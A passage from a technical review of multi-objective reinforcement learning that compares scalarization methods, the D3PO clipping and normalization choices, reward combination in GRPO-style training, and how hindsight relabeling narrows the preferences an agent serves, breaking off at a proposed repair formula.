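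Training such an agent is harder than training on a weighted sum. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that no fixed reward for each state and action can express goals of this kind. Kubo and colleagues therefore recalculate the reward as the policy improves. At equal weights and τ = 1, a policy with a return of (8, 2) has weighted shortfalls of 1 and 4, so the next update counts the second objective about 20 (e³) times as heavily as the first. A penalty keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Putting a Chebyshev score into an ordinary algorithm works less well. Dornheim reports that an earlier attempt of this kind reached a hypervolume of 938 out of 1,155 in Deep Sea Treasure. One likely reason is that standard updates assume the scores of single steps add up to the score of the whole return, which is not true of Chebyshev scores.

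Kubo and colleagues compared the methods on a small task with four states, using 100 preference vectors. The weighted sum recovered only corners of the front, CAPQL covered it unevenly, and their own method covered it more uniformly. They then trained neural networks on eight larger tasks and ranked six methods on each. Their method had the best average rank on hypervolume, 1.75, against 4.25 for the weighted sum and 4.12 for CAPQL. Its lead on expected utility was small, 3.12 against 3.88 for the weighted sum, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The proofs do not cover neural networks, and these metrics do not measure whether each w produced the right return. Jiang and colleagues also found smooth Chebyshev the most robust option on highly non-convex fronts, but they too judged it by hypervolume.

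Under Chebyshev scalarization, a preference weight applies to the shortfall from the ideal point, so its meaning depends on where that point is set. In the example above, suppose the developer overestimates the best return on the first objective and sets the ideal point to (20, 10). At equal weights, the agent then delivers (10, 0) instead of (5, 5), because the overestimate inflates the shortfall on the first objective. Developers rarely know the true ideal point, so Kubo and colleagues, like Jiang and colleagues, estimate it from observed returns. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention* rescales each return by the lowest and highest values seen in training, which removes the dependence on units but makes the meaning of w depend on the returns the agent has achieved so far.

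### PD-MORL and its interpolator

PD-MORL, a method by Basaklar and colleagues, multiplies the weighted sum by the cosine similarity between w and the estimated return. In their efficiency and latency example, this lowers the efficient action's score from 0.91 to 0.68 and the inefficient action's score from 1.09 to 0.13, so the agent chooses the efficient one. But the cosine similarity causes another problem, because the best return for a given w often doesn't point in the direction of w.

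Basaklar and colleagues correct for this with an interpolator. With two objectives, they first train agents at the fixed preference vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) and record the direction of each agent's return. The interpolator then maps any other preference vector w to a direction between the recorded ones, which replaces w in the cosine similarity. Each w therefore specifies a position within the range of solutions that the first agents found.

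The mapping can only be as good as the solutions it is fitted to. In Hopper, the agent with all its weight on the first objective scored (1778, 4971), and the agent with all its weight on the second scored (3533, 3165). Each did better than the other on the objective it was supposed to ignore. The agent with equal weights scored (1227, 1310), lower than either of them on both objectives. An interpolator fitted to these solutions steers the agent toward relatively less of the first objective when the user asks for more of it. Hopper was also the only one of five robot tasks where PD-MORL had a lower hypervolume than the best competing method. Basaklar and colleagues acknowledge the unrepresentative solutions as a limitation and suggest tuning the training settings.

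### Asking for a minimum instead

Dornheim's method, gTLO, replaces the preference vector with minimum levels. With two objectives, the user sets a threshold for the first. In each state, the agent considers only the actions whose estimated return on the first objective exceeds the threshold, and picks the one with the highest estimated return on the second. If no action qualifies, it picks the one with the highest estimated return on the first. The network takes the threshold as input, so one agent can handle different thresholds.

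If the possible returns are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), an agent asked for at least 3 on the first objective and as much as possible on the second should choose (4, 4). In Deep Sea Treasure, gTLO found an average of 98 percent of the Pareto-optimal trade-offs, while the weighted sum found 20 percent. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) proves that an agent can find a Pareto-optimal policy above given minimum returns, if one exists, by solving a suitably designed problem with those minimums as constraints.

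A threshold is in the same units as the return, so changing the scale of the other objective does not affect it. But the user must know which levels are realistic, and in the three-policy example a request for at least 5 yields (10, 0). gTLO also requires the reward with a threshold to be zero until the last step of the episode. This works for finding a treasure or finishing a metal cup, but not for a robot that earns a speed reward at every step.

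### When a step is the right response

If a user's satisfaction is the weighted sum, a step-like response is correct. At w = (0.7, 0.3), (10, 0) is worth 7 to this user and the compromise (7, 3) is worth only 5.8, so an agent that compromises gives the user less. The sudden switch at 0.5 is also harmless, because the user is almost indifferent between the two extremes near that point.

Dornheim nevertheless lists sudden changes in policy and missing balanced solutions among the practical harms of weighted sums. Both harm a user who sets a dial to the middle and means "halfway between". According to Kubo and colleagues, which solutions are needed depends on the kind of satisfaction that a developer wants to allow for. The corners of the front are enough if every user has a weighted sum in mind, but any point on the front may be needed if users agree only that more of each objective is better.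 A user who prefers (4, 4) to both (10, 0) and (0, 10) cannot have a weighted sum in mind, because no preference weights give that ranking. A developer would learn more from asking users to make a few comparisons like this than from the weights they enter.

Randomizing doesn't satisfy everyone who wants a compromise, either. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages (5, 5) over many episodes, but each episode still gives the user one of the extremes. This may be acceptable if a robot repeats the task all day, but useless if the task is run only once.

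The choice also affects evaluation. With weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weighted-sum agent in the table has an expected utility of 7.5, and the Chebyshev agent has 6.7. The standard metric scores the Chebyshev agent lower for giving the even response that some users want. A fair test has to score each agent by what its users were told w means.

The weighted sum does not explain every missing trade-off. Ambadkar and colleagues keep the weighted sum and still find broader fronts than earlier methods, which they take as a sign that problems in training play a significant role.

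## How conflicting objectives weaken the effect of the preference during training

For every preference vector w, some behavior maximizes the weighted sum, but training may fail to find it. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this failure to conflicting learning signals, which cancel out when standard algorithms combine the objectives. Their algorithm, D3PO, therefore applies the preference weights later in each update. It also includes the penalty for identical behavior mentioned earlier.

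### One training update

Suppose the walking robot receives w = (0.5, 0.5) for speed and energy saving, and takes a long stride. PPO learns from that stride as follows:

1. The simulator returns one reward for speed and another for energy saving.
2. PPO uses these rewards and the critic's estimates to compute an advantage for each objective. Suppose the long stride has an advantage of +4 on speed and −3 on energy saving.
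3. PPO multiplies the advantages by the preference weights and adds them: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5.
4. PPO divides the stride's probability under the policy it is updating by its probability under the policy that took the stride. This ratio, ρ, starts at 1. The stride's score is ρ times 0.5, so making the stride more likely raises the score.
5. Clipping limits the score. With D3PO's settings, once ρ exceeds 1.2, a further rise earns nothing.
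6. PPO computes the gradient of the average score, which is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, and takes a small step that way. It usually repeats steps 4 to 6 several times on the same data.

The cancellation happens in step 3. The weighted advantages are +2 and −1.5, so they sum to only 0.5, although their magnitudes total 3.5. Ambadkar and colleagues found that the share lost in this way reached 65 percent in some tasks. They also found that the gradients of the separate objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36 to 53 percent of training steps on simulated robots. Conflict was less common early on, when learning to stay upright helped every objective, and increased as the policies approached the Pareto front.

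### Why cancellation is not an error in itself

The 0.5 in step 3 is correct for this user, because the long stride brings a small net benefit at equal weights. The sum is 3.3 at w = (0.9, 0.1) and −2.3 at w = (0.1, 0.9). It changes sign at a speed weight of about 0.43, where the user is indifferent to the long stride. The preference affects training through this sum, so the training signal should be weak near that weight.

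If J₁ and J₂ are the policy's average returns on the two objectives, the gradient of the weighted return is w₁∇J₁ + w₂∇J₂. This sum is zero at a policy that maximizes the weighted return, which is where training should stop, so any nonzero gradients there cancel completely. Successful training would therefore also produce frequent gradient conflict near the Pareto front.

The loss of magnitude is also easy to reverse by dividing the combined advantages by their standard deviation across the batch, as many implementations do. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) note in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that this stops correlation between rewards from affecting the size of the combined signal.

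But rescaling cannot make the signal more accurate. Suppose the estimates are +4 and −3, with independent errors of about 1 each. If each has a weight of 0.5, their weighted sum is 0.5, with an error of about 0.7. Conflict can therefore slow learning by making small net benefits hard to distinguish from noise. Weighting the advantages later doesn't help, because the algorithm still adds the same noisy estimates.

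Evidence from training on several tasks at once also suggests that conflict matters less than it might seem. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding the tasks' losses, with standard regularization and stabilization, matched or beat more complex methods. They suggest that many of those methods work partly as regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training signal, rather than by resolving conflicts.

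Updates for different preferences can also cancel, which could lead more directly to preference collapse. A preference-conditioned network shares its parameters across all preference vectors, and early in training it may hardly distinguish between them. Updates at w = (0.9, 0.1) then make the long stride more likely, and updates at w = (0.1, 0.9) make it less likely. Their signals of 3.3 and −2.3 average 0.5, the same as at equal weights, so the network learns a compromise until it begins to use w. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that hiding w from an agent amounts to averaging over the preferences in this way. Ambadkar and colleagues measured cancellation between objectives, not between preferences. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that replayed data can cause collapse too.

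### Clipping each objective separately

D3PO clips the score for each objective before it applies the preference weights. For objective i, with advantage Aᵢ, the clipped score is

Lᵢ = E[min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)],

where E is the average over the data, ε is 0.2, and the clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. The policy then maximizes the sum of wᵢLᵢ. Ambadkar and colleagues call this late-stage weighting.

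Both orders provably give the same gradient as long as ρ stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, they differ only when the objectives conflict, meaning that their advantages don't all have the same sign. The table shows the number that multiplies the gradient of ρ for the long stride at equal weights. A positive number makes the stride more likely.

| Ratio ρ | Weight, then clip | Clip, then weight |
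|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −1.5 |

When the probability ratio is above 1.2, the usual order produces no gradient, because the combined advantage is positive and PPO has already raised the stride's probability as far as clipping allows. D3PO drops the speed term but keeps the energy term, which lowers that probability again. In a similar example, Ambadkar and colleagues say the usual order destroys a valid learning signal by producing a zero gradient. But the signal that D3PO keeps discourages a stride that still benefits this user on balance.

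Whenever the two orders differ, the extra gradient in D3PO moves ρ back toward 1, and so moves the policy back toward the one that collected the data. Late-stage weighting thus discourages large changes to actions that help one objective and harm another. This could well stabilize training, and it fits the suggestion by Kurin and colleagues that such methods work as regularization, but it does not convey w more faithfully. Late-stage weighting also has no effect if an algorithm uses each batch for a single update, as Olaleye and colleagues did, because ρ is then still 1.

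### Normalizing each objective separately

D3PO also normalizes each objective's advantages to a similar spread, which changes the meaning of a preference weight. Olaleye and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training on the weighted sum of the raw rewards follows w. If the algorithm divides each reward's advantage by the reward's standard deviation σₖ, training follows wₖ/σₖ instead. If the speed reward's standard deviation is four times the energy reward's, a request for equal weights has the same effect as weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on energy applied to the raw rewards.

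Normalizing each reward can help. In Snake, the reward for eating a corpse is a hundredth of the penalty for dying, so normalization would give the preference weight for eating corpses more influence. But the effect of a preference weight then depends on how much each reward varies in the current data, which changes during training.

Developers of language models face a similar choice about whether to normalize rewards before or after adding them. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation to get each answer's advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this can hide useful differences. With two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0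 and 2, about −0.7 and 0.7. Their method normalizes each reward before adding, which doubles the advantages in the second case.

Normalizing each reward before adding them, rather than after, raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent in training a small language model to use software tools. *Two is better than one* (2026) also reports better results on mathematics tests from normalizing each reward first. Neither order removes a real conflict between rewards, though. If one answer is correct but too long and the other is short but wrong, each answer's advantages for correctness and length cancel exactly at equal weights under both methods. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly objects that adding normalized advantages still implicitly weights the rewards and is open to the same interference.

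Liu and colleagues also found that a weight can have little effect even when the model doesn't have to interpret it. They trained separate models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with a weight of 1 on correctness and a different weight on length for each model. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

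They attribute this to a difference in difficulty, because the models learned to write short answers much sooner than correct ones. Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct restored the effect of the length weight, so that lowering it steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

### A penalty for identical behavior

To counter preference collapse, D3PO changes w slightly to get a nearby preference vector w′, and then compares the policy's action probabilities under the two. It adds this penalty to the policy's loss:

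λ E[(KL(π(·|s, w) ‖ π(·|s, w′)) − α‖w − w′‖₁)²]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. ‖w − w′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in the preference weights. α sets how much the behavior should differ for a given change in w, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Ambadkar and colleagues use α = 1 and λ = 0.01.

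For example, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.45) are 0.1 apart, so the penalty is zero when the divergence is 0.1. A policy that behaves identically under both has a squared error of 0.01. A policy that changes too much also incurs a penalty, which discourages sudden jumps.

The penalty does not depend on the direction in which behavior changes. A robot that slows down when the speed weight rises can satisfy the penalty as well as one that speeds up, so the policy can learn which way to respond only from the reward. Where one gait is best over a range of w, Ambadkar and colleagues expect the reward to outweigh the penalty, so that the policy still settles on the few good behaviors available in the environment.

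They tested both settings on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with one objective for forward speed and another for low control effort. Without the penalty, the hypervolume was 2.32 (in units of 100,000, as for the other figures on these robots). With λ from 0.01 to 1, it was between 3.72 and 3.76. At α = 0, where the penalty discourages any difference in behavior, the hypervolume was 2.50. It was highest at α = 1 and fell to 3.20 at α = 10, where the penalty requires very large differences.

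### What D3PO's results show

In the main comparison, Ambadkar and colleagues trained every method for five million steps with five random seeds. On Humanoid, D3PO had a hypervolume of 4.03, against 2.08 for the best competing method, and an expected utility of 556, against 367. On Ant, a four-legged robot with separate objectives for speed in two perpendicular directions, D3PO had a hypervolume of 2.88, against 1.17, and an expected utility of 398, against 216.

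They then removed parts of D3PO in shorter runs of 1.5 million steps. Each cell gives the hypervolume followed by the expected utility.

| Robot | Weight, then clip | Normalize, weight, then clip | D3PO without the penalty | Full D3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 / 287 | 2.67 / 401 | 2.32 / 383 | 3.76 / 511 |
| Hopper | 1.23 / 238 | 1.25 / 245 | 1.22 / 242 | 1.30 / 247 |
| Ant | 1.53 / 271 | 1.60 / 275 | 1.86 / 309 | 1.91 / 314 |

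In Ambadkar and colleagues' Humanoid results, normalization and separate clipping improved the hypervolume by about the same amount. Normalization raised it from 1.50 to 2.67, and clipping separately raised it to 3.76. These figures don't support their conclusion that separate clipping matters substantially more than normalization, particularly on Humanoid. Separate clipping accounts for most of the gain in both hypervolume and expected utility only on Ant. The penalty makes a large difference on Humanoid but very little on Ant, where the gap between 1.86 and 1.91 is well within the uncertainty.

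On Humanoid, the Pareto front shrank to a single point when the researchers either applied the weighting before clipping or removed the penalty against identical behavior. They interpreted this as preference collapse, but a front also has only one point whenever one return dominates all the others, even if the agent behaves differently under each preference w. For example, a robot that walks well under one w and stumbles in a different way under each of the others would produce a single point. The version that applied the weighting before clipping kept the penalty, so its single point could have either cause.

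Hypervolume and expected utility together can sometimes show that an agent's returns vary with w. If test preferences are evenly spread, an agent with the same return under every w has an expected utility E equal to the average of its returns on the two objectives. The reference point here is −100 on each objective, so such an agent's hypervolume cannot exceed (E + 100)². On Ant, D3PO's expected utility of 398 gives a limit of 2.48 × 10⁵. Its hypervolume is higher, at 2.88 × 10⁵, so its returns probably do vary with w. On Humanoid, its expected utility of 556 gives a limit of 4.30 × 10⁵ and its hypervolume is only 4.03 × 10⁵, so a single policy that ignored w could have earned both scores.

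D3PO's front on Humanoid has more than one point, since its sparsity is above zero. The results show that D3PO finds better trade-offs, but because of the metrics' limitations described earlier, they don't show how reliably w selects among them.

### Combining the rewards earlier

Huang and colleagues measured the response to w directly, and their results favor a different order. They trained a simulated G1 humanoid robot on the walking task and five style preferences described earlier, and compared four ways of combining the objectives:

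- Reward-level combination adds the weighted rewards first, so a single critic learns to predict their total.
- Advantage-level combination keeps a critic for each objective and adds the weighted advantages before clipping.
- Loss-level combination clips each objective separately and then adds the weighted scores, as D3PO does.
- The fourth method is gradient surgery, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). When the gradients of two objectives point in opposing directions, it removes from each the part that opposes the other.

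Preference-reward responsiveness is the slope of a return against a preference weight, averaged over each sweep from 0.05 to 0.95. Self-responsiveness is the average slope for the objective whose weight rises, and leakage is the average size of the slopes for the other objectives. Selectivity is the average self-responsiveness divided by the average leakage, so a value above 1 means the intended changes are larger than the others.

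The settings are evenly spaced, so the average slope depends only on the two ends of the sweep, and a gradual rise gets the same score as a single jump of the same size. The self-responsiveness of 0.454 in the table below means that the return rose by about 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Leakage also includes changes that a trade-off requires. If a robot uses more energy when the speed weight rises, the extra energy use counts as leakage even if no faster gait could avoid it. With only two objectives, any agent that responds in the right direction has a selectivity of exactly 1, because the intended change in one sweep is the leakage in the other.

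The table shows the averages over three training runs on the G1 robot.

| Objectives combined at | Hypervolume | Self-responsiveness | Leakage | Selectivity | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.761 |
| Advantages | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.409 |
| Losses | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.414 |
| Gradients, with surgery | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 2.07 | 0.393 |

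Combining the rewards first gave about three times the hypervolume and twice the self-responsiveness of the other methods, but also more than twice the leakage. Huang and colleagues see this as a trade-off between the range and precision of control. They suggest that keeping the objectives separate for longer helps prevent them from interfering with each other.

The lower leakage is partly due to a weaker response, since an agent that ignored w would have no leakage. With advantage-level combination, self-responsiveness was 0.040 for energy and 0.009 for smoothness, compared with 0.295 and 0.165 with reward-level combination. For smoothness, a higher weight produced a higher return in only 53 percent of comparisons, little better than chance. The agent barely responded to two of its five preferences, which can't be seen from the averages in the table.

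Cancellation can't easily explain the large gap between reward-level and advantage-level combination. Advantages are calculated linearly, so with accurate critics the same conflicts cancel and the result is the same whether the algorithm adds the weighted rewards before that calculation or the weighted advantages after it. In the formulas that Huang and colleagues give, the remaining difference is in what the critics must predict. Reward-level combination needs only a prediction of the total, while the other methods need six separate predictions, one for each style and one for the task.

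The agents with separate critics may simply have learned less well. All four methods give the task reward the same fixed weight, but it reached 0.761 with reward-level combination and only about 0.4 with the others. Gradient surgery, which directly removes the conflict between gradients, did not help. It should have done better than the other late methods if conflict were the main obstacle.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment in MimicKit, another framework for training simulated humanoids, and the results support this reading. All three methods they tested there learned the task about equally well, with task rewards between 0.858 and 0.870, and the gap in self-responsiveness almost disappeared.

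| Objectives combined at | Hypervolume | Self-responsiveness | Leakage | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 |
| Advantages | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 |
| Losses | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 |

Reward-level combination now had the lowest hypervolume instead of the highest. It still had the most leakage and the lowest selectivity, as it did in a variant where the target direction changed during the walk. Combining objectives later therefore gave less leakage and higher selectivity in both frameworks.

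In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with nine objectives, the agents hardly responded to w. Self-responsiveness was 0.026 with advantage-level combination and below 0.003 with the other two methods. With those two, raising one objective's weight changed the other objectives, on average, more than seven times as much as it changed that objective.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ambadkar and colleagues use "early" to mean weighting the advantages before clipping, which is Huang and colleagues' advantage-level method. D3PO's ablations do not include the reward-level method, which did very well on the G1 robot. The studies therefore conflict most directly over the effect of switching from advantage-level to loss-level combination, which raised the hypervolume considerably on Humanoid and Ant but made almost no difference on the G1 robot or in MimicKit.

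Their training setups differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | D3PO's ablations | G1 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives in w | 2 | 5 |
| Rewards outside w | None | A task reward with a fixed weight |
| Training steps | 1.5 million | 1.2 billion |
| Simulations in parallel | 4 | 4,096 |
| Penalty for identical behavior | Yes, except in one version | No |

Clipping is one likely reason, because the order matters only when ρ leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Ambadkar and colleagues report that clipping affects a substantial fraction of their updates. They use only four simulations, whereas each update on the G1 robot uses more than 65,000 steps of experience. Their estimates are therefore likely to be noisier, so limiting large changes could help more. If ρ rarely leaves the range on the G1, the two methods should give nearly the same result there, as they did. Counting how often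 each setup clips conflicting advantages would test this explanation.

Training length may also matter. The G1 runs were 800 times as long as D3PO's ablations, so the ablations may mainly show which version learns fastest. The fixed task reward could also reduce the differences, because it encourages the G1 robot to keep walking whatever the value of w. On Humanoid, by contrast, putting all the weight on low effort removes any reward for speed.

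The penalty for identical behavior is another difference. D3PO without the penalty is the version closest to the loss-level method on the G1 robot, and on Humanoid its front shrank to a single point. Much of the benefit of separate clipping may therefore depend on the penalty. Testing both orders with and without the penalty, and measuring self-responsiveness each time, would separate the effect of clipping from that of the penalty.

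The design of the network can also affect how much the agent responds to the preference w. *PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) normalizes the advantages, weights them and then clips, an order that did worse than D3PO. But its humanoid controller contains five expert networks, and a fixed formula uses w to set how much each one contributes, so w affects the output even if training gives little incentive to use it. In tests of recovery from falls at five settings, as the weight moved from saving energy to resisting disturbances, average energy use rose from 463 to 666 joules and the success rate rose from 62 to 97 percent, with both increasing at every step.

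## How relabeled training data narrows the preferences an agent serves

PPO, the algorithm that D3PO builds on, uses each batch of experience for a few updates and then discards it. Off-policy algorithms store experience in a replay buffer, a large memory of single steps, and learn from it many times, even after the policy has changed. For a preference-conditioned agent, each entry holds the state, the action, the separate rewards, the next state and the preference vector w that the agent had at the time. Training draws small random samples from the buffer.

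Some developers edit these entries so that the agent learns more from the same experience. Hindsight relabeling replaces the w in an entry with the trade-off the agent achieved. If a robot received (0.5, 0.5) and earned 8 for speed and 2 for energy saving, the relabeled entry has w = (0.8, 0.2), as though the operator had asked for that trade-off. Relabeling can leave the agent behaving well for only a narrow range of preferences.

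### Why relabeling works for goals

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced relabeling for agents that have to reach a goal. In its simplest example, an agent flips one bit at a time in a string of n bits and receives a reward of −1 at every step until the string matches a target. When the string is long, the agent almost never reaches the target by chance, so almost every episode earns the same low reward. Relabeling stores each episode a second time with its final string as the target, which gives the algorithm an example of success to learn from. A standard algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with it.

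The substitution is valid because a goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do, so the recorded steps remain accurate under any goal. The new goal is also one the agent reached. *ACDER* (2020), a later paper on the method, reports that adding four or eight relabeled copies for each original worked best, so 80 to 89 percent of the buffer can have a substituted goal.

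Changing the preference attached to recorded steps also leaves those steps accurate. The buffer stores the reward for each objective separately, so the algorithm can recompute the weighted reward for any w, and Yang and colleagues use this to train on randomly drawn preference vectors. But an agent does not reach a preference the way it reaches a goal, and an agent pursuing the assigned preference might produce a different trade-off from the one recorded. The jog from the first section earned 7 for speed and 3 for energy saving, so relabeling assigns it w = (0.7, 0.3), although the sprint is the best gait at that w. The stumbling gait earned 5 and 1, half the sprint's 10 and 2, so relabeling assigns both gaits w = (0.83, 0.17).

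Relabeling can narrow the range of preferences in the training data. If a robot keeps shuffling forward and falling over, its relabeled entries all have nearly the same preference w, and the critic doesn't train on the others. The labels alone don't mislead the critic, since an off-policy critic can learn from a stumble labeled (0.83, 0.17) that stumbling earns little under that preference.

In PD-MORL, Basaklar and colleagues instead use relabeling to spread the training data over the whole range of preferences. A robot that saves energy moves slowly and falls less often, so it fills the replay buffer with more steps than a fast one. To correct this imbalance, they store each step with several randomly drawn preference vectors.

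### The clipping fault

Achieved rewards can be negative but preference weights cannot, so the usual formula sets negative rewards to zero and then divides each value by the total. If a robot achieves 3 for speed and −2 for energy, the values become 3 and 0, and the relabeled preference is (1, 0). The preference would be the same if the energy reward were −0.1 or −200. An objective whose reward is always negative, such as energy, can therefore never receive any weight, no matter how little energy the robot uses.

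Bonin, Strickland and Durand describe this fault in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). On the four simulated robots where they expected it to matter, 86 to 100 percent of relabeled preferences either put all the weight on one objective or spread it evenly. Their fix replaces the clip by rescaling each reward using the lowest and highest values seen for it. If speed has ranged from 0 to 5 and energy from −4 to 0, achieved values of 3 and −2 become 0.6 and 0.5, and the relabeled preference is about (0.55, 0.45).

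The table shows how relabeling under each formula affects agents trained with CAPQL, the algorithm that adds an entropy term to the weighted sum. The effect size is Cohen's d, which is the difference in average expected utility between agents trained with and without relabeling, divided by the standard deviation among runs.

| Robot | Effect with clipping | Effect with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, two objectives | −1.41 | +0.04 |
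| Swimmer | −1.50 | −0.48 |
| HalfCheetah | −1.80 | −0.63 |
| Walker2D | −12.0 | −2.16 |
| Hopper, two objectives | −2.01 | −3.48 |

The −12.0 is inflated because the runs varied unusually little. Hopper is a control because clipping rarely changes its rewards, which are seldom negative. Rescaling removed the harm from relabeling on Ant and reduced it on the next three robots. But relabeling still did great damage on Hopper, so clipping cannot explain all of the harm.

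### How often relabeling does harm

With the rescaled formula, Bonin and colleagues tested four algorithms in nine environments, for a total of 36 settings. CAPQL draws its training preferences from a cone around equal weights. GPI-PD keeps a set of preference vectors it has trained on and, in each state, takes the action it estimates is best for the requested w under any of them. The other two algorithms are hybrids, designed to separate the effect of the learning rule from the effect of how training preferences are drawn. Eight of the environments are simulated-robot tasks, and in the ninth a car has to climb a hill. Each environment has two or three objectives. Every run lasted 150,000 steps, and nearly every setting had at least 16 random seeds.

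Relabeling harmed 19 of the 36 settings, meaning that d was −0.5 or lower and its confidence interval excluded zero. It clearly improved one and had no clear effect on the other 16. The largest loss was d = −4.03, for GPI-PD on HalfCheetah. The one gain was d = +1.03, for GPI-PD on the three-objective Ant, where expected utility rose from 108 to 124. The harm depended more on the environment than on the algorithm. Each algorithm had four or five harmed settings, but relabeling harmed all four algorithms on the three-objective Hopper and none on Humanoid.

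Ending an episode when the robot falls, as Hopper normally does, makes the damage worse, at least on the two-objective version. Letting episodes continue after a fall shrank the effect from −2.86 to −0.51. But the damage does not require early endings, because HalfCheetah and Swimmer episodes never end early and both were among the worst affected under GPI-PD.

### Abandoned preference mass

Bonin and colleagues defined abandoned preference mass to describe what the harmed agents had lost. It is the share of preference vectors on a test grid that an agent has abandoned, judged against a baseline trained without relabeling. For each vector w, the evaluator finds the highest return, weighted by w, on the saved Pareto fronts of both the agent and the baseline. The agent has abandoned w if its highest return is less than 90 percent of the baseline's.

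Suppose the baseline robot can sprint and stroll, but the relabeled robot can only sprint. If the weight on speed is a, the weighted sum of returns is 2 + 8a for the sprint and 9 − 3a for the stroll. The sprint's sum is less than 90 percent of the stroll's when a is below 0.57, so the relabeled robot has abandoned 57 percent of the preferences. The measure is based on returns, so a robot with only one gait would have abandoned none if that gait returned 9 on both objectives.

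The formula makes sense only when returns are positive. If the baseline's best weighted return is −10, then 90 percent of it is −9, which the baseline itself does not reach. This can easily happen with cost objectives unless the evaluator first shifts the returns.

In the harmed settings, relabeled agents abandoned 69 percent of preferences on average. Across the 32 settings with usable fronts, the effect size and the share of preferences abandoned had a rank correlation of −0.73. Bonin and colleagues also counted how many distinct trade-offs an agent effectively offers, giving less weight to those that are best for only a few preferences. That number fell from 2.6 to 1.9 on average, but its correlation with the effect size was only 0.40.

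The correlation of −0.73 is weak evidence about the cause. Abandoned mass and expected utility are computed from the same returns, so a large loss in one almost has to show up in the other, as Bonin and colleagues acknowledge. High abandoned mass also does not always indicate narrowing. The CAPQL agent on the two-objective Hopper had abandoned 100 percent of preferences but still offered varied trade-offs, all worse than the baseline's, which looks like general deterioration. Bonin and colleagues found better evidence for narrowing when they examined four badly harmed settings preference by preference. In three of them, the agent still did well near the trade-offs it had achieved in training but much worse elsewhere.

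### Evidence about the cause

In a further experiment with CAPQL on the two-objective Hopper, Bonin and colleagues varied the share of steps that they relabeled:

| Share relabeled | Effect |
|---|---|
| 25% | +0.15 |
| 50% | +0.02 |
| 75% | −0.49 |
| 100% | −3.48 |

The agent apparently tolerates relabeling as long as a reasonable minority of its data keeps the requested preferences, and the collapse comes when almost none does. This is only one algorithm on one robot, and the paper is unclear about how the buffer worked. It describes relabeled entries as stored next to the originals, in which case half the data would keep the requested preference even at 100 percent relabeling. The researchers interpret the result as showing that collapse needs near-total substitution, but that follows only if relabeling overwrites the originals.

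The harm from relabeling does not seem to come mainly from noise in the achieved trade-offs. If noisy labels gave the critic bad targets, it should have trouble fitting the relabeled data. Bonin and colleagues measured the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the critic's estimate for a step and a second estimate made from the reward and the next state. It was smaller on relabeled data than on data with the requested preference in 34 of 36 settings. The harm also tended to be greater where the critic fitted the relabeled data relatively well, though that correlation was weak (0.36, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.68). On the two-objective Hopper, making the labels less noisy by basing them on the rest of the episode instead of a single step recovered only 7 percent of the lost utility.

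Random relabeling is a more direct comparison because it edits the same entries and differs only in which preferences it puts there. With CAPQL, its effect was −0.15 on Hopper and +0.12 on Swimmer. The intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate loss, but on Hopper it did far less damage than relabeling with achieved preferences. This supports the view that the harm comes from the narrow choice of preferences rather than from relabeling itself.

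Bonin and colleagues also conclude that short, failed episodes cause a disproportionate share of the loss on Hopper. When they relabeled only episodes of at least 200 steps, which contain 76 percent of all steps, they recovered 61 percent of the loss. But this filter also left about a quarter of the data with its requested preferences. Leaving a random quarter unrelabeled worked at least as well, reducing the effect from −3.48 to −0.49 in the table above. The two experiments used different relabeling formulas, so the comparison is rough, but the filter may have helped mainly because it relabeled less data.

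The same reasoning applies to a filter that rejected relabeled entries with high temporal-difference errors. It rejected 12 to 25 percent of all relabeled entries and recovered 62 percent of the loss on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, short of the researchers' 70 percent standard.

### Mixing achieved and requested preferences

Bonin and colleagues' repair keeps relabeling but moves each preference only part of the way:

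w_used = (1 − λ) w_requested + λ w_achieved

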